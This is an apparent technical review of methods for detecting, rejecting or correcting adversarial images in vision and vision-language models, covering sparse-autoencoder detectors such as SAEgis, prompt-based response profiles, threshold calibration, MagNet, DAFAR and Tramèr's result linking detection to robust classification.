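A single neuron in these models often responds to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) shows a neuron in CLIP that responds to both cellphones and rulers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has a direction in activation space, and the directions overlap.

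Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts: wheel as (1, 0), beak as (−0.5, 0.87) and leaf as (−0.5, −0.87). A picture of only a beak gives activations of −0.5 and 0.87, and neither activation represents "beak" by itself.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that this overlap is one cause of adversarial examples. Let h be the activations, v_j the direction of concept j (with length 1) and a_j the strength of that concept in the picture. Reading concept j from the activations gives

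v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i),

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. The sum is interference. It stays small for ordinary pictures, because most concepts are absent, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. In small networks built to test the idea, PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with the ones the theory predicted. If the same thing happens in large models, attacked pictures should activate unusual mixtures of concepts, which a detector could look for.

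A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations v by way of a list of features z, which is usually much longer than v and mostly zeros. An encoder computes the features and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

z = ReLU( W_encᵀ (v − b) ) and v̂ = W_decᵀ z + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

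‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the copy gets worse. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the features. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest features.

In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could rebuild the picture of a beak by setting the beak feature to 1. It could also set wheel to 1, beak to 2 and leaf to 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both settings reproduce the picture exactly, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so training favours the first. More generally, the penalty favours using a single feature for a pattern that recurs across many pictures, and people often have words for such patterns. But training uses no labels, so a feature isn't guaranteed to match something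 people have a word for.

### How well features match concepts

Pach and colleagues scored each feature by the similarity among the pictures that activate it. In each CLIP layer they tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best sparse-autoencoder feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the size of the autoencoder. They asked people which of two sets of pictures was more focused on one concept, and their answers agreed with the score 79% of the time. Changing a single feature could make LLaVA mention a concept or leave it out, so the model uses at least some of these features.

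Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that this score, averaged over all features, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, although Pach and colleagues designed it for single features. They also compared features with attributes that people had labelled in bird photographs. An attribute such as "striped belly" may be split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies, and groups of up to three features matched the labels better than any single feature. Even these groups did much worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the original activations with the labels. So the separate features miss a good deal of the activations' information about the attributes.

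### How SAEgis finds and counts attack-related features

A sparse autoencoder can help detect attacks only if its features preserve whatever makes the attack work. In a preliminary test, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one CLIP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Accuracy on pictures that had fooled CLIP every time rose from zero to only 1% or 2% at three earlier layers and 11% at the last, so most of the attack survived.

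SAEgis uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, and works as follows:

1. Train a TopK sparse autoencoder on the activations at one point in the model, using 500,000 training samples. It has 32,768 features and keeps the 64 largest.
2. Run 800 clean and 100 attacked pictures through the model with the request "Describe this image." For each picture x, score feature i by score_i(x) = (max over t of a_{i,t}) · log(1 + n_i), where a_{i,t} is the feature's activation at image token t and n_i is the number of image tokens where it is active.
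3. Subtract each feature's average score on clean pictures from its average on attacked ones, and keep the 256 features with the largest differences.
4. For a new picture, count how many of the 256 are active at each image token and average the counts over the tokens. Call the result N(x).
5. Flag the picture if N(x) exceeds a threshold τ.

The logarithm in the second step stops widespread features from dominating. A feature that peaks at 4 and is active on only one token scores 2.8, and one that peaks at 1 and is active on 200 tokens scores 5.3. Without the logarithm, the scores would be 4 and 200.

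The threshold is the 98th percentile of N(x) on 100 held-out clean pictures. SAEgis needs attacked pictures to choose its features but not to set this threshold.

Recall stabilized only with at least 128 features, which suggests that these attacks change many features slightly rather than triggering a single "attack" feature. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was almost the same for clean and attacked pictures. Reconstruction error is more useful in recovery testing, which compares different layers, while this autoencoder reconstructs only one.

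### Results on the attack and dataset used to choose the features

The SAEgis tests used three attacks that transfer between models (SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack). They covered three sets of pictures, two of everyday photographs and one of medical images. Each test had 100 clean and 100 attacked pictures. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are attacked, and recall is the detection rate.

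The table compares SAEgis with two other detectors. The dense baseline skips the autoencoder and checks whether a picture's activations are closer to the average for clean pictures or the average for attacked ones. PIP gives the model an irrelevant question and trains a classifier on the model's attention patterns. The three-layer versions combine two layers of the image encoder with the projection layer.

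| Detector | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 | F1 on medical images, FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one layer | 98.3% | 88.4% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| Dense, three layers | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| PIP | 97.8% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| SAEgis, one layer | 98.1% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.7% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 93.4% |

Three-layer SAEgis did best on the everyday photographs, with F1 scores between 98.5% and 100%. Its lowest F1 score was 92.8%, for M-Attack on medical images. The precision and recall in that test imply five false alarms in 100 clean pictures, more than twice the 2% target. Missing the target by this much is unsurprising because the threshold depends on the two or three highest counts among 100 pictures.

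The dense baseline did slightly better overall, so the sparse features don't seem to help when the attack and dataset are familiar. The argument for using them depends on how well they transfer to new datasets.

The precision figures also hold only if half of all pictures are attacked. If only one in a hundred were attacked, precision would be about 33% at 97% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

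### Suppressing a feature to repair an attack

In models that control robots, a sparse-autoencoder feature can also help undo an attack. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial patches, small printed patterns that disrupt a robot's actions when they appear in a camera's view. They found a feature whose activation rose and fell as the patch appeared and disappeared. When a linear probe on the model's ordinary activations detects the patch, the system subtracts part of that feature's contribution.

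When the patch appeared ten times per task, the probe detected 85% of its appearances, with a false-positive rate of 0.71%. Suppressing the feature raised one robot model's success rate under attack from 26.0% to 32.4%, which recovered less than a quarter of the loss from its attack-free rate of 54.4%. Suppressing the feature all the time cut the attack-free rate to 35.2%, presumably because the feature also contributes to normal behaviour.

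### Response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far work with CLIP-style models without looking inside them. They compare each picture's embedding with those of 70 prompts covering seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. These prompts are separate from the ones the model uses for classification. The 70 similarities form the picture's response profile, which the method summarises in 43 numbers.

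| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| Total positive response, average, spread and maximum in each category | 28 |
| How evenly the response is divided among categories, and the gap between the top two | 2 |
| Disagreement between prompts with similar meanings | 5 |
| Effect of averaging each response with those of similar prompts | 3 |
| Distance from clean pictures in the two strongest categories | 2 |
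| Change when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast | 2 |
| Length of the picture's embedding | 1 |

To measure disagreement, the method links each prompt to the prompts with the most similar text embeddings. It then adds up

Σ A_ij (s_i − s_j)²

over the linked pairs, where s_i is the picture's similarity to prompt i and A_ij is the weight of the link. If two linked prompts have similarities of 0.28 and 0.27, the squared difference is 0.0001. If an attack lowers the second to 0.18, it becomes 0.01, or 100 times as large. The distance from clean pictures is a squared Mahalanobis distance, as in Lee and colleagues' detector, but computed from the responses to one category's prompts.

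Two of the 43 numbers add no information as defined. The embedding's length is always 1 because the method rescales every embedding to that length, and the average disagreement per prompt is the total disagreement multiplied by a constant.

A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked pictures, turns the 43 numbers into a score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it with three image encoders (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt) on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, three collections of small photographs. They used five attacks, including Flow, which bends the picture slightly instead of changing its colours. The L∞ budget was 0.04 (about 10/255) on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and 0.03 (about 8/255) on STL-10.

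When trained and tested on the same attack, the detector had a ROC-AUC that ranged from 0.910 to above 0.999 over the 45 combinations. For ViT-B/16, the table compares this detector with one that uses only the model's confidence in its predicted class.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, profile | CIFAR-10, confidence | STL-10, profile | STL-10, confidence | Tiny-ImageNet, profile | Tiny-ImageNet, confidence |
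|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | 0.900 | 0.980 | 0.674 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.986 | 0.926 | 0.970 | 0.697 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.704 | 0.982 | 0.626 | 0.995 | >0.999 |
| Flow | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.995 | 0.748 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| AutoAttack | 0.990 | 0.944 | 0.994 | 0.882 | 0.999 | >0.999 |

The profile is far better than confidence alone on STL-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet confidence does as well or slightly better with this encoder. The profile's main advantage is consistency. With ConvNeXt on Tiny-ImageNet, confidence reached only 0.681 against Flow, while the profile reached 0.994.

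Much of the profile's performance comes from altering the image. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the 30 category numbers alone detected 74.1% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Adding the two numbers for small alterations raised this to 88.3%, and the full set reached 92.9%. One of the two alteration numbers compares image embeddings directly, without the prompts, so the prompts don't account for all of the profile's performance.

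The alterations also account for most of the running time, because the image encoder processes four versions of every picture. The full detector took 29.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 picture on an Nvidia A100 graphics card, compared with 12.8 milliseconds without the alterations and 5.9 milliseconds for the confidence check.

Prompts can also be used to fit a detector without attacked pictures. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) use ten prompts about damage to the picture, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They compute each prompt's similarity to 200 clean pictures, then find the weighted combination of the ten similarities that varies most across those pictures. A picture's detection score is its value for that combination. CLIP runs separately from the protected model, so the detector needs no access to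 that model.

### Learned features compared with listed parts

These methods need no part labels, and a builder can cover a new kind of object by writing another prompt.

Sparse-autoencoder features are harder to interpret than UnMask's, which are named parts such as wheels and have a clear meaning even when the extractor detects them wrongly. People have to infer what a sparse-autoencoder feature represents, usually from the images that activate it most. SAEgis works without this step, but its alarm then indicates only that an unusual number of features were active.

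The wording of a prompt does not reliably indicate how it will behave. Krakover and colleagues found that one prompt separated clean from attacked pictures poorly even though it was close in meaning to two that worked well. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe a CIFAR-10 picture whose response was divided almost evenly among the seven categories, with an entropy of 1.923 out of a possible 1.946. The detector must be relying on small differences between responses, which a person would struggle to interpret.

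SAEgis and the response profile look for general signs of an attack. They don't check whether the picture's content fits the predicted label, so they provide no replacement label. To correct predictions, a builder would have to learn which features normally accompany each class, the equivalent of UnMask's class-part matrix.

### Concepts with assigned meanings

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fixes the meaning of some features in advance. The user names concepts, such as "beard" or "eyes". A vision-language model labels which pictures contain each concept, and a segmentation model marks where it is. The autoencoder learns to predict each concept's presence and location from the protected model's activations, and 36 unlabelled features capture what the named concepts leave out. The method replaces human annotators with other models, whose mistakes carry over into the concepts.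 It also suits objects and parts better than textures or abstract qualities, which are hard to outline.

Each concept gets a score between 0 and 1, which Ding and colleagues treat as the probability that the model represents the concept. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of these scores. A score of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20, while a score of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.67.

FGSM attacks usually made the concepts less certain. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they raised average entropy in layer 4 of a vision transformer from 0.223 to 0.379, compared with 0.246 for unattacked images that the model misclassified. But on ImageNet, attacks lowered the entropy in the transformer's first layer from 0.225 to 0.171. Ding and colleagues suggest that an attack can make predictions of a few concepts too certain in some layers and make predictions less certain in others. The performance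 of a detector that flags only high entropy would therefore depend on the choice of layer.

With one chosen layer per network, entropy alone detected FGSM examples with ROC-AUCs of 0.974 and 0.940 on CelebA, and 0.948 and 0.869 on ImageNet. The 0.869, for a ResNet-18, is surprisingly high given that the average entropy in the chosen layer rose only from 0.185 to 0.186. Ding and colleagues tested detection only against FGSM, so these results don't show how concept entropy responds to stronger attacks.

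### Whether concept features stay stable

A detector based on concept features needs them to stay fairly steady when a harmless input changes slightly. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this in three language models (Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B). (The lead author is not the Li who developed ROCK.) They found that changing a single word or word fragment could replace most of a text's active features, even though a probe on the model's own activations still recognised the text's general subject or tone. Swapping one word for a synonym, with no adversarial intent, typically changed about three in ten active features.

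These figures come from language models, and a one-word edit has no exact counterpart in a picture, so they can't predict SAEgis's false-alarm rate. They are still a reason to test it on clean pictures with small crops, blurs and changes of lighting. In the language models, the most strongly active features stayed on when words were replaced with synonyms, so the strongest features may be the safest to rely on. But when SAEgis scores a picture, it counts a barely active feature the same as a strong one.

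## Setting the threshold, then rejecting or correcting

Every detector that outputs a score needs a threshold. SAEgis missed its false-positive target in one test, partly because its threshold was based on only 100 clean images. The builder also has to choose whether to reject or correct the images the detector flags.

### Setting a threshold from clean scores

A builder can set a threshold without any attacked images. Suppose the builder has scored n clean images from a calibration set, which nobody used to fit the detector, and wants a false-positive rate of at most α. Yun and colleagues sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank

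k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags any image that scores above this value. With n = 5,000 and α = 5%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 4,750.95, so the threshold is the 4,751st smallest score.

This works because a new clean image from the same source as the 5,000 is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 ranks when added to them. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top 250, which has a probability of just under 5%.

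The argument depends on exchangeability, which means shuffling the calibration scores and the new score would not change their joint distribution. The builder therefore has to finish the detector before scoring the calibration set, because images used for fitting often get lower scores than new ones. The calibration images also have to resemble the images the system will receive once deployed.

The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With 18 images and α = 5%, k would be 19, so no score could serve as the threshold and the detector would never flag anything. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 images.

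Yun and colleagues tested the rule on RLT, their combination of recovery and logit-layer testing. They used separate sets of CIFAR-10 images for each step: 40,000 to fit its networks, 5,000 to fit its percentiles, 5,000 to set the threshold and 5,000 to check it. The detector flagged 279 of the last 5,000 (5.58%), against a target of 5%. Chance easily explains the difference, because setting the threshold and measuring the result each add a random error of about 0.3 percentage points.

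The 5% limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets a builder might draw, and a single small set can give a rate far above it. The table shows the results when Yun and colleagues drew 100 calibration sets of each size.

| Calibration images | Average false-positive rate | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 7.12% |
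| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 5.76% |

One in 20 of the smallest sets gave a rate above 8.32%. The spread for the largest sets is probably an underestimate, because sets of 2,500 drawn from the same pool share many images.

### When the clean images change

A threshold can fail completely if the images change after calibration. Yun and colleagues altered clean images in five ways. For each alteration, they applied the original threshold, then set a new one from images altered the same way.

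| Change to the images | False-positive rate, original threshold | False-positive rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

Recalibration fixed the false alarms every time, but it requires a new set of clean images, and someone has to notice that it's needed. A sudden rise in flagged images could come from a new camera or an attack, and it may not be possible to tell which from the detector's scores alone.

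A higher threshold also lets more attacks through. Yun and colleagues measured this in a related experiment with a simpler score, which compares each altered image with its original. When they calibrated on cropped images alone, the detector caught 96.12% of attacks but wrongly flagged 26.61% of mirrored images and 22.31% of noisy ones. When they calibrated on all three kinds together, it wrongly flagged between 4.26% and 5.61% of each kind but caught only 88.41% of attacks.

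A single threshold can also suit some classes better than others. If a detector gives clean cats higher scores than clean ships, most of its false alarms will be cats. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, deal with this by setting a separate threshold for each predicted class. Their detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the protected model and learns to give attacked images their original labels. The score is

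A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the protected model's predicted class).

The system rejects an image labelled "cat" if its score reaches the 95th percentile of scores for calibration images that the protected model also labelled "cat". If a class has fewer than 20 such images, the system uses one threshold for all classes. On three datasets, the false-positive rate averaged between 5.13% and 5.55%.

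Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more calibration images. On STL-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far had about 75 images per class, so each threshold depended on about the four highest scores.

### Why most alarms are false

Freitas and colleagues tested UnMask on a set in which half the images were adversarial. It detected 96.75% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 9.66% of the benign ones. With that mix, about 91% of flagged images are attacks.

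Suppose instead that a system receives 100,000 images and 100 are attacks. At the same rates, UnMask flags about 97 of the attacks and 9,650 of the clean images, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

In this example, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.1%, a hundredth of the measured rate, and the detection rate did not drop.

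The best threshold therefore depends on how common attacks are. Yun and colleagues define overall accuracy as

(1 − p) · (clean images accepted with the right label) + p · (attacked images flagged or given the right label),

with both quantities in brackets as shares. The table applies this to RLT under FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

| False-positive rate | Clean images handled correctly | Attacked images handled correctly | Overall, 1% attacked | Overall, 50% attacked |
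|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% | 91.57% | 81.60% |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 88.56% | 90.04% |
| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 84.73% | 90.93% |

The strictest limit on false alarms is best when attacks are rare. Raising the limit from 1% to 5% improves overall accuracy only if more than about 14% of inputs are attacks.

A builder often doesn't know p, and an attacker can change it. To handle this, Yun and colleagues prove that overall accuracy is at least the product of the two shares, and they choose the threshold with the highest product, which here gives a 10% false-positive rate. The smaller of the two shares is a tighter lower bound, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of them. It guarantees 88.53% accuracy at the 5% setting but only 84.60% at the 10% setting, so a builder who wants the highest worst-case accuracy should choose 5%.

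### When refusing is worth the cost

Overall accuracy gives equal weight to refusing a clean image and accepting an attack, but in most uses one is far worse than the other. The classical theory of rejection, which goes back to Chow's work in 1957, assigns each its own loss. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) gives the resulting rule, which is to refuse whenever the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from refusing. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of 0.1, the system should refuse when the label has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

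When attacks are rare, this rule favors refusing only if acting on a wrong label is much more harmful than refusing. In the example with 100,000 images, an alarm means only a 1% chance of an attack, so acting on a wrong label would have to be at least about 100 times as harmful, leaving aside the classifier's ordinary mistakes. That could well be true of missing a stop sign, but probably isn't true of misfiling a holiday photograph.

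How much trouble a refusal causes depends on the fallback. If a person spends ten seconds on each flagged image, the 9,747 alarms in the example take about 27 hours to check. A vehicle might slow down and stop instead, but then anyone who can trigger the detector can stop the vehicle. Taking another picture is easy, but it won't help if the perturbation is on the object itself.

Some theoretical work sets a much stricter goal than good average performance. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a setting where an adversary chooses a sequence of inputs, and the learner must never give a wrong label but may refuse some inputs, while trying to limit the number of refusals. One optimal strategy in the theory of selective classification is to answer only when all classifiers that fit the training data agree. This is impractical for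 a deep network because far too many sets of weights fit the data to check them all.

### Rejecting on the classifier's own confidence

A system can also reject inputs without a separate detector. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) rejects an input when the classifier's highest class probability is below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off leaves fewer errors among the accepted inputs but rejects more inputs overall. This method is unreliable against attacks on an ordinary classifier, because an attacker can keep altering the input until the network is confident of the wrong label.

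Adversarial training makes a classifier's labels harder to change, but it doesn't always make confidence a better guide to errors. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many adversarially trained classifiers on coverage, the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs. Several training methods raised accuracy under attack but worsened the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, so more of the remaining errors had high confidence and escaped rejection.

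Suppose classifier A labels 60 of 100 attacked images correctly and classifier B labels 50 correctly, and each accepts only the 50 images it is most confident about. If B's 50 errors are its 50 least confident predictions, it makes no mistakes on the images it accepts. If A's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, it makes about 20. In this case, B is the better choice for a system that can reject images, even though A is more accurate across all 100.

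Sournac and colleagues propose a training method, EV-AT, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 9/11, or 0.82, while evidence of 0.5, 0 and 0 gives it only 0.43. The system rejects an input when the probabilities are too evenly spread.

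During training, an attack searches for the perturbation that distorts the evidence most, and the network learns to keep its evidence for clean and attacked images similar. On CIFAR-10, this gave a better combination of robustness and uncertainty than earlier methods, but it requires retraining the protected model.

### MagNet: reject large changes, undo small ones

A system can correct a label only if some evidence of the true class survives the attack. UnMask looks for that evidence in the object's parts. MagNet, an earlier defence, and DAFAR, a later one, instead try to rebuild a clean image and classify that. Both reject an image that seems too badly altered to rebuild.

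*Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced MagNet. It trains an autoencoder to copy clean pictures, so the autoencoder reproduces normal pictures well and unusual ones badly. MagNet then has three steps:

1. Measure the difference between the image and its copy, and reject the image if the difference is too large.
2. Run both through the protected model, and reject the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much.
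3. Otherwise, return the protected model's label for the copy.

The second step catches attacks that change the pixels very little. A confident network gives almost the same probabilities to quite different raw scores, so MagNet divides the scores by a temperature before computing the probabilities. For two classes, raw scores of 60 and 20 normally give the first class a probability of almost exactly 1, and so do scores of 40 and 20. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.88.

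MagNet sets its thresholds using clean validation images. On CIFAR-10, it used one detector of the first kind, with a false-positive limit of 0.5%, and two of the second kind, with limits of 1% each. Clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. The detectors should account for at most 2.5 points of that loss, so classifying copies instead of originals probably caused the rest.

Against attackers who knew only the protected model, MagNet handled between 76.3% and 100% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, depending on the attack. These figures count a rejected attack as correct, so they don't measure how many labels MagNet recovered. Detection and reconstruction complemented each other against Carlini-Wagner attacks. When the attacks were set to produce only slight confidence in the wrong label, the model usually labeled the reconstructed copies correctly. At higher confidence, reconstruction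 helped less and the detectors caught more. MagNet did worst at intermediate confidence levels, where an image could be altered too much to repair but too little to reject, though it still handled over 80% correctly.

When the attack took the reconstruction step into account, accuracy fell to almost zero. As a countermeasure, the system could choose at random among eight autoencoders. An attack on one of them nearly always succeeded if the system chose that one, but the defense held for more than 90% of images if it chose any other. On average, it held for about 81%. The test didn't include an attack on all eight at once. Later the same year, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported attacks that defeated MagNet with only slightly larger perturbations.

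### DAFAR: rebuild the image from the model's own features

MagNet's autoencoder is separate from the protected model, so an attack on the model may barely affect the autoencoder. In *DAFAR*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) use the protected model's feature layers as the first half of the autoencoder. A decoder network then rebuilds the picture from those features. An attack that distorts the features should also spoil the reconstruction. On handwritten digits, FGSM moved the features almost three times as far as random noise of the same strength did.

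DAFAR subtracts the reconstruction from the input and gives the difference to a small anomaly detector. If the anomaly score is above the threshold, the system discards the image. Otherwise it classifies the reconstruction, which tends to remove weak perturbations.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold at three standard deviations above the mean score of clean images for handwritten digits, and two for CIFAR-10. If the scores were normally distributed, the false-positive rates would be 0.13% and 2.3%. The measured rates were 0.16% and 3.49%. Their printed formula divides the standard deviation by the number of images, which must be a mistake, because it would put the threshold almost at the mean and flag about half of all clean images.

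The rate may be higher on CIFAR-10 because the scores aren't quite normally distributed, or because Liu and colleagues computed the threshold from the training images, which the networks had already learned to reconstruct. Setting the threshold by ranking the scores of a separate calibration set would avoid both problems.

On an equal mix of clean and PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images, DAFAR's accuracy was close to 100% at every attack strength tested. As with MagNet, this figure presumably counts discarding an attack as a success. Liu and colleagues mainly considered attackers who didn't know about the defence, so the result is not evidence that DAFAR avoids MagNet's weakness. DAFAR also isn't quite an add-on, because they trained the protected model and the decoder together.

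### One batch, rejected or corrected

UnMask's results allow a comparison of rejection and correction on the same images. This example uses a batch of 10,000 images from UnMask's easiest set of classes (car, person and train) and assumes that every attack fools the undefended classifier, a ResNet-50 that labels 98% of clean images correctly. With correction, UnMask correctly labels 94% of clean images and 92% of images attacked by MI-FGSM with the smaller L2 budget. For rejection, the example uses the detection rate of 96.75% and the false-positive rate of 9.66%, and assumes that false alarms are equally likely whether the original label was right or wrong. Those two rates come from a DenseNet-121, so the resulting counts are only illustrative.

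| Attacked images in the batch | Defence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 9,702 | 298 | 0 |
| 100 | Rejection | 8,765 | 182 | 1,053 |
| 100 | Correction | 9,398 | 602 | 0 |
| 5,000 | None | 4,900 | 5,100 | 0 |
| 5,000 | Rejection | 4,427 | 253 | 5,320 |
| 5,000 | Correction | 9,300 | 700 | 0 |

When 100 images are attacked, correction gives twice as many wrong answers as no defence. It fixes the labels of 92 attacked images but changes the labels of 396 clean ones from right to wrong. Correction gives more right answers than no defence only when more than about 4% of images are attacked.

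Rejection gives the fewest wrong answers in both batches, but its value depends on what happens to the rejected images. If a person labels all 1,053 correctly, the total rises to 9,818 right answers, 116 more than with no defence. The person checks about nine images for each mistake avoided. When half the images are attacks, a person would have to label more than half the batch, so correction becomes much more attractive.

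A system can also combine rejection and correction, as MagNet and DAFAR do. With UnMask, it could correct a label only when one class matches the visible parts clearly better than any other. If a bicycle's visible parts matched "motorbike" equally well, the system would send the image to a person.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far use their verifier only to reject inputs, though it could also supply replacement labels because it learns to recover the original ones. It is 85.70% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92.98% for the protected model, so using its labels for clean images flagged by mistake would probably turn some right answers into wrong ones.

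### Why robust detection implies robust correction

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejection is closer to correction in difficulty than it seems. If an attacker can use any perturbation within the budget, a detector that works at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that works at ε/2, and vice versa.

Let f be a classifier combined with a detector. For each input, it returns either a label or ⊥, which means "rejected". Call f robust at distance ε on an image x with true label y if two conditions hold:

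- f(x) = y, so it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly.
- For every x̂ within distance ε of x, f(x̂) is either y or ⊥.

An ordinary classifier g is robust at distance ε/2 on x if g(x̂) = y for every x̂ within ε/2 of x.

This construction turns the detector f into a classifier g. Given an input x̂, g runs f and returns its label if there is one. If f rejects x̂, g searches every point within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and returns the label of that point.

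Suppose f is robust at distance ε on x, and an attacker moves x to some x̂ no more than ε/2 away. If f accepts x̂, its label is y. If f rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because the clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find another point x′ first, but

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is within ε of x, and since f accepts it, its label must be y. Either way, g returns y.

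For example, suppose a single pixel has a clean value of 120 and ε = 8, and f accepts values from 118 to 121, labels them "bicycle", and rejects everything else between 112 and 128. An attacker changes the value to 124, and f rejects it. The search covers 120 to 128 and finds 120 and 121, both labelled "bicycle".

We can turn a classifier g that is robust at distance ε/2 on x into a detector f. Given an input x̂, f computes g(x̂) and searches every point within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g labels differently. If there is one, f rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns g(x̂).

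f accepts the clean image x, because g gives the label y to everything within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x to an x̂ up to ε away and g gives x̂ a wrong label. The midpoint (x + x̂)/2 is within ε/2 of both x and x̂, so g labels it y. The region searched around x̂ therefore contains a point with a different label, and f rejects x̂. If g labels x̂ correctly, f returns either y or ⊥, and both are allowed.

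Tramèr states both results for any measure of distance, but the second proof requires a midpoint between the two images, which exists under the L2 and L∞ norms.

Both arguments apply to each image separately, so the new system is robust on at least as large a share of images as the old one. However, the second construction can lower clean accuracy because it rejects any clean image that lies too close to a differently labelled point, even if g labels that image correctly.

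Tramèr compares the first construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result isn't a valid message, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

### Why nobody can simply run the search

The new classifier is unusable in practice because the search takes too long. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can move by up to 4 in either direction, which gives up to 9³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Gradient methods search faster but can miss an accepted point. In the other direction, failing to find a nearby point with a different label doesn't prove that none exists.

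The result still matters because the construction needs no extra training data, only a finished detector and more computation when classifying an image. Tramèr argues that data, not computation, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but this accuracy doesn't carry over to new images. If Tramèr is right, a slow classifier with extraordinary robustness would be almost as surprising as a fast one. Nobody has proved this view, and the argument is weaker if extra computation at test time helps a lot.

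### What this means for published detection rates

Tramèr's result can be used to check whether a detector's reported performance is believable. If a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, then a classifier exists that is robust on 90% at 4/255. The best comparable classifier at the time reached about 79%.

Many papers report only detection and false-positive rates, so Tramèr used a cautious estimate:

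robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false-positive rate − missed attacks − classifier's clean error.

Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier much better than the best available. These 12 include the density and dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the Mahalanobis detector and NIC.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
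|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | Handwritten digits | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
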